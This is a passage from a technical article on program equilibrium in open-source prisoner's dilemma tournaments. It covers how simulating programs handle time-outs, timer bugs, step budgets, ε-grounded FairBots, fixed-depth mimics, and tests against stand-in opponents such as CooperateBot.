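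All of this assumes one run per level. To estimate p − q, a program might run its opponent twice, once assuming that the program itself cooperates and once assuming that it defects. If the two runs share half of the remaining time, each gets a quarter, and ten seconds allows only six levels before a run has less than a millisecond. The number of runs also doubles at each level. Cooper and colleagues describe the same growth in three-player games, where each program has to simulate two others, and call it "a hydra of simulations".

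### Choosing the default

Defecting by default is safe because a mirror program that does so gets at least 1 point against every opponent that runs out its timer. But it also defects against its own copy, the opponent with which cooperation matters most, so the two score no better than a pair of DefectBots.

Defaulting to cooperation solves that problem but lets an opponent gain by stalling. Against a mirror program with a five-second limit, an opponent can wait six seconds and then defect. The mirror program stops the run, cooperates by default and gets 0, while the opponent gets 3. Raising the limit to 9.9 seconds doesn't remove the incentive to stall, but it makes stalling riskier, because the opponent then has to answer in the last tenth of a second before the deadline and gets 0 if it misses the deadline against a defector.

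The better default depends on which opponents time out. Suppose six do: four are mirror programs that will copy this program's default, and two are stallers that will defect regardless. Cooperating with all six earns 8 points, and defecting against them earns 6. With three of each, both choices earn 6. Applied to the opponents that time out, the rule p − q > 1/2 means that cooperating is better if more than half of them are mirror programs and the rest are stallers.

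Some organisers choose the default themselves. One tournament for Python programs stops any program that falls into infinite recursion and counts it as defecting. The entrants then have no default to choose at the top level, but two plain mirror programs are certain to defect against each other.

### What a time-out is evidence of

An opponent that doesn't answer in time may be doing a hard calculation, such as searching for a proof that the program running it will cooperate. Such a search is a good sign, because it is a way for the opponent's choice to depend on the program's. The time-out doesn't show that the search will fail. If the program runs its opponent for five seconds but the actual match allows ten, the opponent may still finish in the seventh second and cooperate.

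The opponent may also be simulating this program, or running something else that never finishes. This too is usually a good sign, because a program that simulates others is more likely to be a conditional cooperator than one that ignores its opponent. It doesn't show what the opponent will do when its own timer goes off, which depends on its default.

Deliberate delay is a sign that a program may defect, because a defector may gain a lot by hiding its strategy and a program that cooperates with cooperators gains nothing. In a 2011 LessWrong discussion about such tournaments, one participant suggested distrusting anyone who takes a long time to decide to cooperate, since they may be working out whether they can get away with defecting. Tit-for-tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, passes this test. A FairBot would never cheat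 a cooperator, but it fails the test if its proof search is long.

Some time-outs have nothing to do with the opponent. The organiser of a contest planned after that discussion warned entrants that the software took three to five times as long as normal in about one run in a hundred, and advised them to leave a margin. In a tournament with thousands of runs, such delays are bound to affect some results.

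An entrant can avoid the question by running only opponents that are sure to be quick. In *The Darwin Game*, about a tournament played with a different game, one entrant worried that dozens of simulations per turn would take too long against slow opponents, and that an opponent might contain a trap to disqualify any program that simulated it. The entrant's program therefore simulated only opponents with at most two opening parentheses in their source code. This is safe, but it limits simulation to very simple programs, which a program has the least need to simulate.

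### How the 2014 programs treated time-outs

In a second LessWrong tournament, in 2014, programs written in Haskell played matches of 100 rounds, with five seconds allowed for each round. They could not read each other's source code, but they could run the opponent from any starting history, against any program, and set a time limit on the run in microseconds. A lone defector got 5 points in a round, two cooperators got 3 each and two defectors got 1 each.

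The entrants disagreed about what to do when a run timed out.

| Program | What it runs | If the run times out |
|---|---|---|
| TwoFacedTit | The opponent against MirrorBot, a plain mirror program | Cooperates |
| VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot | The opponent's next round, after cooperating now and after defecting now | Defects |
| SimpleTFTseerBot | The opponent's last round, assuming that both cooperate until then | Defects |
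| DavidMonRoBot | The opponent against TimeoutBot, a stand-in that uses up the time | Treats the opponent as a simulator and plays tit-for-tat |

TwoFacedTit's limit was only 10 milliseconds. Its author intended the run as a crude test of whether the opponent was simulating TwoFacedTit. An opponent that naively simulates whatever it plays enters an endless regress with MirrorBot, so a time-out suggests that it is a simulator and would detect a defection. After a time-out, TwoFacedTit cooperates. If the opponent answers in time, TwoFacedTit plays tit-for-tat and defects in the last round, when the opponent can no longer retaliate.

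The rule sensibly treats a time-out as evidence about the opponent's method, but it doesn't account for deliberate delay. A program that waited 11 milliseconds and then defected would get 5 points from TwoFacedTit in every round where the rule applied.

VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot made the opposite choice. It cooperated only if its simulations showed that the opponent would punish a defection, so it defected if a simulation didn't finish. This protected it from stallers, but in a repeated game a single mistaken defection can lose a program many points. The organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times, and in one run VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot defected against TwoFacedTit in round 43 for no apparent reason. TwoFacedTit retaliated, and the two defected for the rest of the match. In another run TwoFacedTit defected first, in round 50, with a similar result. Neither program was meant to behave randomly,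 and participants suspected that unusual processing times caused the defections.

DavidMonRoBot ran each opponent against TimeoutBot under a time limit to test whether the opponent simulated other programs. An opponent that doesn't simulate other programs answers immediately, while one that tries to simulate TimeoutBot gets stuck. DavidMonRoBot played tit-for-tat against the simulators. Against the others, it simulated a few rounds ahead to find out how it could score the most points.

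If an opponent times out against TimeoutBot, it is probably a simulator, because DavidMonRoBot chose TimeoutBot to make simulators time out. The test can still mislead. A simulator with a shorter timer of its own gives up on TimeoutBot and answers within DavidMonRoBot's limit, so it looks like a program that doesn't simulate. A program that stalls without simulating looks like a simulator. According to the author, only three programs in the field didn't simulate: DefectBot, AnderBot and SimHatingTitForTat. Plain tit-for-tat would therefore have done about as well.

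The same author limited DavidMonRoBot's simulation to a few hundred milliseconds of its five seconds, so that other programs would be less likely to time out while simulating it. An entrant who wants to be recognised as a cooperator has good reason to write a fast program. How fast it needs to be depends on the opponent's limit, and a few hundred milliseconds is many times longer than the 10 milliseconds TwoFacedTit allowed.

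### Stalling in 2013

In 2013, a participant called Quinn entered a program that cooperated with CooperateBot, apparently as bait for programs that test how an opponent treats CooperateBot. Against every other program, it slept for nine seconds and then defected.

Quinn expected any opponent that ran the program twice to see how it behaved and defect, leaving both with 1 point. But the program sleeps for nine seconds, so running it twice takes 18 seconds. An opponent without a timer would exceed the ten-second limit and get 0 instead, as predicted in the objection to the 2013 scoring.

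The nine-second sleep in Quinn's program worked against at least one opponent. An entry by a participant called HonoreDB first ran its opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot, and it timed out against Quinn's program. The delay may still have been a mistake, because HonoreDB's entry could be fooled into cooperating and did cooperate with a program that defected against everyone. If it would also have cooperated with Quinn's program, the sleep lost Quinn 2 points without lowering HonoreDB's score, since a program gets 0 whether it times out or cooperates with a defector.

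Quinn had also heard that some entrants might delete any sleep instructions from an opponent's code before running it. Hoping to detect this, Quinn included a condition based on the clock that could never be true in an unaltered run. No entrant had written a program that deleted sleep instructions. Such a program would have to find every way of wasting time, and a long pointless calculation is harder to recognise than a sleep instruction.

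Entrants who used timers were mostly safe from this. In the discussion after the results, someone proposed a "Hawkbot" that would waste 9.999 seconds and then defect. The reply was that it would get 1 point against any sane opponent, which would have a timer and defect when it went off. That is true of timers that default to defection, the same timers that make two mirror programs defect against each other.

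### Timers that misfire

A reliable timer is hard to write. When Alex Mennen tested a way of stopping the 2013 programs after ten seconds, a program in an endless loop ran for about 18 seconds. The timer was a sleeping thread, and Scheme guaranteed only that it would sleep for at least ten seconds, so it could wake late. A participant warned that the problem would get worse when programs ran each other, because every nested copy would start its own timer thread and all the threads would compete for the processor. An organiser can run the timer as a separate process, which the entrants couldn't do.

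In 2014 nested timers produced a plainly wrong result. A participant wrote TrollBot to check that a serious entry would defect against it. TrollBot ran its opponent against MirrorBot for at most 10 milliseconds and played the opposite of the move the opponent returned. If the run timed out, it cooperated. A sample program called SmarterMirrorBot used the same test and also cooperated after a time-out, so the two should have cooperated for all 100 rounds and scored 300 points each, but TrollBot won 500 to 0.

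Another participant worked out what had happened.

1. TrollBot started a 10-millisecond timer and ran SmarterMirrorBot against MirrorBot.
2. Inside that run, SmarterMirrorBot started its own 10-millisecond timer and ran MirrorBot against MirrorBot, which never finishes.
3. TrollBot's timer had started first, so it went off first. It did this by raising an exception, a signal that interrupts the running code.
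4. The tournament's timing function caught every exception, including those from other timers. SmarterMirrorBot's timer caught the signal meant for TrollBot's and reported that its own run had timed out.
5. SmarterMirrorBot therefore cooperated, and its answer reached TrollBot as if the run had finished normally.
6. TrollBot did the opposite and defected, while the real SmarterMirrorBot timed out and cooperated.

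TrollBot received a C (cooperate) when it should have received a time-out, which its author had not planned. It outscored most of the sample programs and its author's serious entry. The advantage disappeared when the author changed the code to match its comment, which described TrollBot as defecting after a time-out. The participant who found the fault suggested a repair, but warned that the result could still depend on which of two nearly simultaneous events happened first.

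The same difficulty arises outside that tournament. *Simultaneous Timeout expires may raise an exception after the block*, a bug report for the Ruby programming language, deals with nested timers that go off at the same moment. One proposed solution is to raise only the outermost timer's exception and let the inner timers expire silently. But if the code inside catches that exception and carries on, no timer is left to stop it, and it may run forever. This would be an accident in ordinary software, but in a tournament whose language allows programs to catch exceptions, someone could write an opponent that does it on purpose.

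### BudgetBot

A timer that works perfectly can still prevent cooperation. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, illustrates this with a mirror program called BudgetBot. BudgetBot runs its opponent against itself for one second and copies the result, but defects if time runs out.

The post pairs BudgetBot with a program that inspects source code. The inspector replaces each call to itself in the opponent's code with the answer C, then checks whether the edited opponent could still defect. After the edit, BudgetBot has nothing slow left to run, so its timer can't go off and it always returns C. The inspector correctly concludes that BudgetBot is willing to cooperate with a cooperator, so it cooperates.

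In the real match, BudgetBot has to run the inspector. If the inspection takes longer than a second, BudgetBot defects, which is a false negative because the inspector cooperates. The inspector then gets 0 even though it judged BudgetBot correctly.

In the rule for cooperating, p is the chance that BudgetBot cooperates if the inspector does, but the inspector has determined only what BudgetBot does if it learns that the inspector cooperates. If the inspector is too slow to finish within BudgetBot's time limit, p is 0. To fix this, the inspector would also have to check its own speed, which means predicting how long its inspection takes on BudgetBot's clock, including the time spent on that prediction.

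The post adds that BudgetBot can also time out against an ε-grounded FairBot, so the fault isn't specific to inspection. Any program that has to reach a conclusion with limited resources can fail to do so.

### Counting steps instead of seconds

A comment under the post proposes giving each program an allowance of computation steps, or "gas". A program that simulates its opponent gives the simulation part of its own gas, and the simulated opponent can pass part of that on to any simulations it runs.

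Participants in the 2011 discussion had already considered a tournament in which each program would have 10,000 instructions per turn and a standard function for using some of them to run other code. One participant wrote a working version in Scheme. In a demonstration, a program with 10,000 steps ran an endless loop with a limit of 1,000. The loop reached its limit, and the outer program detected this with 8,985 steps left. When the outer program had only 100 steps, it ran out before getting a result.

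Limiting steps instead of time avoids many of the problems with clocks. The step count doesn't depend on how fast or busy the machine is, so the same match always ends the same way unless the programs use random numbers. An inner run can't outlast the outer one, because its steps come out of the outer program's allowance, and there are no competing timers to catch each other's signals. The organiser must still remove clocks and sleep instructions from the language, since sleeping uses time without using steps.

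But two mirror programs still need a default. If each passes on half of its steps, an allowance of 10,000 falls to about 20 after nine levels. Soon afterwards, some program has too few steps to run anything and returns its default, which passes back up the chain as before. One participant in 2011 suggested letting a program register an answer early and replace it if a longer calculation succeeded. This would prevent a program from getting 0 for failing to answer, but its author would still have to choose the early answer.

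BudgetBot's problem also remains. A simulated opponent has fewer steps than the real one, so its behaviour may differ. If an opponent needs 6,000 steps to recognise a cooperator, it will succeed in the real match with 10,000 and fail in a simulation with 5,000. A program that defects when its simulation runs out of steps will then defect against an opponent that would cooperate in the real match.

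A program can also stall within the limit by using up nearly all its allowed instructions. In 2011, one participant predicted that entrants would do this with idle loops to break any program that tried to simulate them. Another planned to submit a version of tit-for-tat that took exactly 10,000 instructions to answer.

A program can also use an idle loop to detect whether it is being simulated. Suppose that an opponent is likely to give its simulations at most half of its 10,000 steps. A program can do 6,000 steps of pointless work first. If it is still running afterwards, it must be in the real match, and it can defect. In a simulation, it runs out of steps before it can defect, so the simulator never sees the defection. The Scheme version's author pointed out that a program can't just look up how many steps it has left. It has to use steps to find out, and it stops if it uses too many.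 The trick therefore takes many steps, but a program that plans to defect anyway has little else to use them for.

The contest planned after the 2011 discussion measured time in seconds and had the same weakness, since a program that knew it should have a tenth of a second could recognise a simulation by its shorter allowance. The organiser responded by keeping the true limit secret and announcing only that it was between a hundredth and a tenth of a second. The organiser called this a hack, and it also made it harder for honest programs to divide up their time, because they didn't know how much they had. Cooper and colleagues announce no allowance and instead stop the simulations at random, so a program running inside one cannot tell how many levels are above it.

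## Simulations that stop at random or at a set depth

A mirror program can end its chain of nested runs without using a clock. The ε-grounded FairBot does this by chance:

```
with probability ε:
    return C
otherwise:
    run the opponent against this program
    return the opponent's answer
```

Against CooperateBot, both branches return C, so it always cooperates. Against DefectBot, it cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies DefectBot's D. Under the 2013 payoffs, it averages 1 − ε points against DefectBot, which averages 1 + 2ε.

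Suppose that two copies, A and B, meet with ε = 0.1. A has one chance in ten of cooperating outright. Otherwise it runs B, which has one chance in ten of cooperating outright and otherwise runs A again. Eventually one of these nested programs cooperates outright, returning C, and each program above it copies that move. B's move comes from a separate chain with its own random numbers, but that chain also ends in C, so the two copies cooperate with probability 1. The code contains no instruction to defect, so a D can enter a chain only from an opponent with different code.

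### Choosing ε

Let L be the average number of levels in a chain, counting the top program. The top program is one level, and with probability 1 − ε it simulates another program, which starts a chain of the same average length. So L = 1 + (1 − ε)L, which gives L = 1/ε.

A large ε keeps the chain short but makes defection more tempting. As the rule p − q > 1/2 implies, ε must be below 1/2 for cooperation to be the best reply under the 2013 payoffs. Randomising doesn't help the opponent either. An opponent that cooperates with probability x gets cooperation in return with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, so its average score is

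1 − x + 2(ε + (1 − ε)x) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)x.

This rises with x if ε is below 1/2, so an opponent that randomises only lowers its own score.

A small ε makes the simulations take longer. If 200 levels fit within the ten seconds, a chain overruns when none of the first 200 programs cooperates outright, which has probability (1 − ε)²⁰⁰.

| ε | Average levels | Chains that overrun | Points lost to each DefectBot |
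|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 13% | 0.01 |
| 0.03 | 33 | 0.2% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 10 | fewer than one in a billion | 0.1 |

Under the 2013 scoring, when a program overruns, its partner loses 2 points and the program itself loses none. With ε = 0.01, two copies average 1.73 points each instead of 2. In a field with equal numbers of copies and DefectBots, the copies score best if they all use an ε of about 0.03.

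Coin tosses end only the recursion that the mirror program itself causes. If the opponent contains an endless loop, an ε-grounded FairBot that runs it will hang too. One fix proposed in the 2013 thread was to give each simulation a very large step limit and defect if the simulation reached it.

Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, called the long exchanges a little wasteful. Two FairBots need only the time it takes to find one proof, whereas two ε-grounded FairBots take longer the smaller ε is, though they always reach the same answer. Oesterheld agreed, and suggested analysing the opponent's code before running it. A program that recognised another ε-grounded FairBot could pick the depth at random in one step, or just return C, since each level only passes the C along. The program would still need ordinary simulation for opponents it didn't recognise.

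### One run gives one sample

If the opponent uses random numbers, running it once shows one move it might make, but not how likely that move is or which move it will make in the real match, where it draws new random numbers. A RandomBot with even odds returns C in half of the runs, so an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 cooperates with it 55% of the time and averages 1.45 points. Always defecting would average 2. A single C also doesn't distinguish a RandomBot from a CooperateBot or from a partner that would have punished a defection.

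Copying one sample still gives the opponent an incentive to cooperate, because the program's chance of cooperating rises with the opponent's chance, even though the program never calculates it.

To estimate the chance that its opponent will cooperate, a program would have to run the opponent several times, but then two such programs may never finish when they play each other. If each run starts two more with probability 1 − ε and otherwise starts none, it starts 2(1 − ε) further runs on average, which is more than one whenever ε is below 1/2. At ε = 0.1, the chance that the runs ever end is one in nine. Raising ε to 1/2 would make them end, but then the opponent would gain nothing by cooperating.

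A variant called NicerBot avoids sampling. It cooperates with probability ε and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent, which it gets from a "reflective oracle". This hypothetical device answers questions about programs, even ones that consult it, so NicerBot is useful in theory but nobody could have entered it in a tournament.

### From a forum comment to a theorem

In the 2013 tournament thread, a participant posting as solipsist described the ε-grounded FairBot, which they called MimicBot, and asked whether there was any literature on programs like it. Someone replied that, as far as they knew, work on program equilibrium had not dealt with random strategies.

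Oesterheld (2018) presented the same program in *Robust program equilibrium*, apparently without knowing of solipsist's comment. The paper credits a conversation with Abram Demski and a forum comment by Jessica Taylor that describes NicerBot. It goes well beyond the forum post by treating the program as one case of a general method for turning strategies for repeated games into programs for a single match.

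The method treats the nested runs as rounds of an imaginary repeated game. The program at the bottom of the chain plays the first round, before seeing any move by its opponent. Each program above it sees one earlier move and responds. Only the move at the top counts for the score. An ε-grounded FairBot plays tit-for-tat in this game, since it starts by cooperating and then copies the move it sees.

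A program for another game can use a different opening move and a different rule for responding. Oesterheld proved that the program inherits properties of the corresponding repeated-game strategy, including how much an opponent can exploit it. Tit-for-tat loses one round to a player who always defects, and the ε-grounded FairBot similarly loses a fraction ε of its matches with DefectBot.

The method covers only rules that depend on the opponent's last move. It leaves out grim trigger, which defects forever after one defection. It also leaves out win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and otherwise switches.

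Two ε-grounded FairBots form a program equilibrium if ε is small enough, and only one of them needs an ε above zero. A plain mirror program, which would run forever against a copy of itself, can therefore cooperate with an ε-grounded FairBot. The chain of simulations is then about twice as long as between two ε-grounded FairBots, because only every other program in the chain can end it.

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, a forum post about programs that predict each other instead of proving things, is more critical of NicerBot. It lists three faults: NicerBot is not a best response to itself, has no obvious extension into something like PrudentBot, and doesn't look like the product of a general theory of decisions. The first fault doesn't carry over to the simulating version in a program game, where Oesterheld's theorem shows that a copy is a best response. The other two faults do carry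 over, and the lack of a PrudentBot-like version matters more in a tournament, because an entrant would like to exploit CooperateBots.

### Fixed-depth mimics

In the same 2013 thread, a participant posting as So8res proposed ending the chain of simulations at a set depth. A rank-0 mimic is CooperateBot. A rank-1 mimic runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the answer, as the sample entry in the tournament's announcement did. A rank-2 mimic runs its opponent against a rank-1 mimic, and so on. To write one, an author puts a counter in the program and has the quining code produce a copy with the counter reduced by one.

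Mimics of any two ranks cooperate. If two rank-3 mimics meet, the first runs the second against a rank-2 mimic, the second runs that rank-2 mimic against another rank-2 mimic, and the ranks keep falling until one of the programs is a CooperateBot. The CooperateBot plays C, and each mimic in the chain copies that move. The number of nested runs is about twice the lower of the two ranks.

A fixed-depth mimic checks how its opponent would treat a mimic one rank lower, whereas an ε-grounded FairBot checks how its opponent would treat the FairBot itself. An opponent that knows the mimic has rank K can exploit this difference by cooperating with every rank below K and defecting against rank K and above.

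| Mimic's actual rank | Opponent plays | Mimic plays | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below K | C | C | 2 |
| Exactly K | D | C | 3 |
| Above K | D | D | 1 |

The opponent gains a point by guessing the rank exactly and loses one by guessing too low. So8res therefore suggested that several entrants submit mimics of different ranks, so that nobody could exploit them all. The recommended minimum was rank 3, because other entrants might make exceptions to defect against CooperateBot and the rank-1 mimic.

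At first So8res thought hiding the counter was essential, but another participant pointed out that an opponent gains little by reading it. An opponent that reads a 9 may be in a real match with a rank-9 mimic or in a simulation run by a rank-10 mimic, and it has to give the same answer in both cases.

So8res also suggested drawing the counter at random from 3 to 1,002. An opponent can exploit this slightly by cooperating with ranks up to 1,001 and defecting against rank 1,002. It can never guess too low, so it gains a point once in a thousand matches and loses nothing. The simulations can also take too long. If only 200 levels fit within the time limit, about four in five pairs of such mimics would overrun it.

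The third problem is serious and comes from the draft code. The original program contained an expression for drawing a random number, but the copies it produced contained the number itself. An opponent that read the mimic's code could therefore cooperate if it contained a number and defect if it contained the expression. The mimic's simulation would always show cooperation, so the mimic would cooperate and get 0. An author can prevent this by drawing the number before submitting the program and writing it into the code.

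Random depth solves the problem of the highest rank. Suppose we choose the rank by tossing the ε-grounded FairBot's coin until it comes up "cooperate". The chance of stopping at the next rank is always ε, however high the count has gone. If the count reaches the rank at which an opponent starts defecting, the opponent gains a point with probability ε and loses one with probability 1 − ε. Defecting therefore loses points on average if ε is below 1/2, the same condition as before.

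Fixed-depth mimics also fail against some programs that search for proofs. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. A rank-1 mimic simulates PrudentBot against CooperateBot and copies the result, so it defects. PrudentBot can deduce this, so it defects against the rank-1 mimic. A rank-2 mimic simulates PrudentBot against a rank-1 mimic, so it defects too, and both sides defect at every higher rank for the same reason. A participant who explained this after the contest concluded that these programs weren't really mimics, since they copy the opponent's move against a different program.

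FairBot, by contrast, cooperates with CooperateBot, so a rank-1 mimic cooperates with FairBot. FairBot can prove this and cooperates in return. The same argument applies to each higher rank in turn, so with long enough proofs, FairBot cooperates with mimics of every rank.

### Simulators that meet provers

The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this trouble with PrudentBot because it simulates the opponent playing against it. Anyone reading its code can see that if the opponent cooperates with it, it will cooperate too. Oesterheld used this fact in the 2022 note to show that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with programs that search for proofs, such as FairBot.

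1. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot finds it and cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot does too, either outright or by copying.
3. So if there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. FairBot finds it and cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot copies the C.

CIMCIC, the program that searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, doesn't need Löb's theorem here because the second step is the statement it has to prove.

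PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot also cooperate with each other if θ is at most 1 − ε, where θ is the minimum rate at which PrudentBot requires opponents to defect against DefectBot. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects. Under the 2013 payoffs, it then averages 1 + 2ε points and the ε-grounded FairBot averages 1 − ε.

These proofs concern a program that uses random numbers, but Peano arithmetic has no built-in notion of chance. Oesterheld therefore treats the random numbers as a string of bits that the program receives as input. For ε = 1/8, the program cooperates outright if the first three bits are all 0. Checking the eight possible values of those three bits is enough to prove that it defects against DefectBot at least 7/8 of the time.

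Combined with earlier results, this means that FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot all cooperate with one another, as long as ε and θ are in the right range. Every pair of them is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is the exception: it defects against all four, and they defect against it. (The ε-grounded FairBot still cooperates outright with probability ε.)

This makes it less important for entrants to agree on a method, which helps in a tournament among strangers. But the note sets aside limits on proof length and assumes that programs either halt or count as defecting. In a real match, FairBot would have to find its proof in time. The simulator adds little time, because FairBot reads the simulator's code without running it, so there is only one run. If FairBot defects because it has run out of proofs to try, the simulator copies the defection and both lose the benefit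 of cooperating.

### Games with more than two players

With three or more players, a program that simulates all its opponents causes the same growth in the number of simulations. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes that with n opponents, each simulation starts an average of n(1 − ε) others. One way to avoid this is to simulate only one opponent, chosen at random.

Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which this isn't enough. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8. Player 1 can do nothing, or take 3 points from player 2 or 3 and give them to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. If player 2 defects and nobody responds, player 2 gets 11. Defecting is unprofitable for player 2 only if player 3 also defects and player 1 takes 3 points from player 2, which leaves player 2 with 5.

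Suppose player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection. Player 2 may have defected to gain points, or to punish player 3 for an earlier defection in a deeper simulation. Player 1 can't distinguish these cases, so it can't determine which player to punish.

Their solution is to give every program the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program looks for the first number below ε. If that is the first number on the list, it plays its opening move. Otherwise it deletes one or more numbers from the front and passes the shorter list to the programs it simulates, including a copy of itself.

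For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.73, 0.42, 0.88, 0.05. A program with the whole list is in round four of the imaginary repeated game, because three numbers come before the first one below ε. To see what everyone did in round three, it runs them with the list starting at 0.42. For round two the list starts at 0.88, and for round one at 0.05. There may be many runs, but they all stop at the same number, so the chain never goes more than three levels below the top program. This lets player 1 see who defected first and makes strategies such as grim trigger possible.

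Cooper and colleagues proved that, with a shared list, these programs can reach almost every outcome possible in a program equilibrium. They can achieve any combination of average scores that the players could produce together, as long as each player scores more than the others could limit it to by punishing it. In the 2013 prisoner's dilemma, one player could cooperate all the time and the other only 60% of the time, for average scores of 1.2 and 2.4. The first player would accept this because the alternative, mutual defection, would give it a score of 1.

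A program might also use private random numbers, which would make its real move differ from its simulated one. In the shared version, any program that simulates it receives a special symbol instead of a move, and can punish it for randomising privately.

Without a shared list, each program has to pass on its own private list. The simulations still end, but a simulated opponent may behave differently from the real opponent because their lists differ. In the three-player game above, universal cooperation is still an equilibrium because each player's score is a sum of separate contributions from the three players' actions. In two-player games, the programs can also reach some outcomes that the original method could not.

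Cooper and colleagues proved that, without shared randomness, programs based on simulation cannot reach every outcome that programs comparing source code can. Exactly which outcomes simulation-based programs can reach is an open question. This limit matters little in a two-player prisoner's dilemma tournament, where the aim is mutual cooperation, which the ε-grounded FairBot already achieves. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends the method to players who hold private information, using programs that decide what to reveal as well as what to do. It also addresses the problem of ending the simulations when there are more than two players.

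### Cooperating with CooperateBot

An ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gives up a point each time. Filan found this sad, and argued that most things a program might meet are less like a strategic player than like a water bottle, which nobody gains by cooperating with.

Oesterheld replied that it depends on who wrote the opponent. Tit-for-tat also cooperates with players who always cooperate, and people still consider it a sensible strategy. An author who knows the theory may also have a reason to submit a CooperateBot. Suppose the author picks a mimic at random by starting at rank 0 and stopping at each rank with probability ε. The author then submits rank 0, which is CooperateBot, with probability ε. An opponent that defects only against rank 0 gains one point in that case. But the rank-1 mimic simulates the opponent against rank 0 and copies its defection, so the opponent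 loses two points with probability ε(1 − ε). At ε = 0.1, the average gain is 0.1 and the average loss is 0.18.

This argument is good when the opponent's author is known to be sophisticated, but weak in an open tournament. Filan pointed out that people submit poor programs, especially when little money is at stake. Oesterheld agreed that an entrant should mostly try to exploit these programs, and guessed that about 30% of entries in such tournaments would not work as strategies. Hardly any would be part of an elaborate scheme of mimics.

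It is hard for a program to exploit CooperateBots without losing the cooperation of other programs. Ideally, it would estimate p − q, but this takes two simulations at each level, so the number of runs multiplies with depth.

A participant in 2013 suggested the simpler approach of first checking for CooperateBot and other exploitable programs, and acting as a mimic only if the opponent is none of these. This check can misidentify a copy of the same program. Suppose the program runs the opponent once against DefectBot and assumes it is a CooperateBot if it plays C. A copy cooperates outright with probability ε, so the program sometimes mistakes it for a CooperateBot and defects. This can happen at every level of the chain, and the levels above copy the defection. With ε = 0.1, each copy cooperates only 47% of the time.

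Another participant proposed reducing the damage by running the opponent against a pure ε-grounded FairBot, without the extra check. The mistake can then occur only in the top two levels. With ε = 0.1, two copies each cooperate 82% of the time, and more often if the check requires two Cs from separate runs against DefectBot. But the program no longer tests how the opponent plays against the program itself. An opponent that can tell the program from the pure version by its code could cooperate with the pure version and defect in the real match.

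## Trying the opponent out against simple programs

A program can avoid the regress of mirror programs by testing its opponent against a simple program that never runs other programs. For example, it can run the opponent against CooperateBot to find out how the opponent treats cooperators. The opponent may run CooperateBot too, but CooperateBot returns C immediately, so the regress stops there. The program doesn't need a coin toss or counter to stop it, though it still needs a timer.

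The drawback is that the program learns how the opponent plays against the stand-in, and has to guess from this how the opponent will play in the real match.

### What two runs can show

CooperateBot and DefectBot are the obvious stand-ins, and they seem to provide a direct way to measure p and q. The table lists the answers of some familiar programs.

| Opponent | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
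|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | C |
| DefectBot | D | D |
| RandomBot | C or D | C or D |
| CliqueBot | D | D |
| Mirror program | C | D |
| PrudentBot | D | D |
| Quinn's 2013 entry | C | D |

PrudentBot and Quinn's entry, the one that cooperated only with CooperateBot, are both exploiters.

If the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot, it is probably a CooperateBot or a RandomBot, and defecting is the best reply to either. If it defects against both, it may be a DefectBot or a CliqueBot, but it may also be a PrudentBot, which would cooperate with the right partner. A tester hopes to see the opponent cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against DefectBot. A mirror program does this and is worth cooperating with, but Quinn's entry does it too and takes 3 points from anyone who cooperates with it.

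Cooperation with DefectBot is strong evidence that an opponent is exploitable, because a program has nothing to gain by faking that cooperation. One participant examined the 2013 entries that had cooperated with a program that defected against everyone, and found that all but two would always have cooperated with a plain DefectBot. Defection against DefectBot is much weaker evidence, since good partners and exploiters both defect against it.

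### JusticeBot

Participants called the 2013 sample entry JusticeBot. It makes the same move that the opponent makes against CooperateBot. Some participants also used the name for a similar program that checks how the opponent plays against FairBot.

Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates when its opponent defects. JusticeBot doesn't meet this definition because, as a rank-1 mimic, it cooperates with an opponent that cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against JusticeBot.

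Under the tournament's payoffs, this trick scores 2 points more than always defecting against each JusticeBot and 1 point less against each CooperateBot. It therefore scores higher overall when there are more than half as many JusticeBots as CooperateBots. One participant recommended it to anyone who expected more JusticeBots than CooperateBots, which is a stricter condition than necessary.

The opponent doesn't need to recognise JusticeBot's code to do this. A participant in 2013 described a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would cooperate with PrudentBot.

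1. CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot, so this program cooperates with CooperateBot.
2. JusticeBot runs the program against CooperateBot, gets C and cooperates.
3. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so JusticeBot would defect against PrudentBot.
4. The program therefore finds no proof that JusticeBot would cooperate with PrudentBot, and defects.

Entrants could also mislead each other about which tests they were using. Before the 2013 deadline, one participant announced a program that would cooperate only with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot, and advised others to take this into account when evaluating their own entries. According to another participant, the submitted program instead defected only against opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot. Anyone who had followed the advice and written a program that cooperated with both CooperateBot and this program would have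 scored 0 against it. The strategy was still poor, because it also cooperates with DefectBot.

JusticeBot does well when no opponent is designed to fool it. In trial runs described in the comments on *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament*, the organiser played various combinations of sample programs against each other, and JusticeBot, MirrorBot and tit-for-tat usually tied for first. None of the sample programs resembled Quinn's entry.

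### Stand-ins that detect copying

A participant in 2013 suggested a stand-in called EBot, which always returns the symbol E. Since E isn't a legal move, few programs would return it unless they copy whatever their opponent returns. An ε-grounded FairBot returns E except when it cooperates outright, whereas DefectBot returns D as usual. One run can therefore give good evidence of copying. However, the test misses any program written as "if the answer is C, return C, otherwise return D", which behaves just like a copying program in a normal match.

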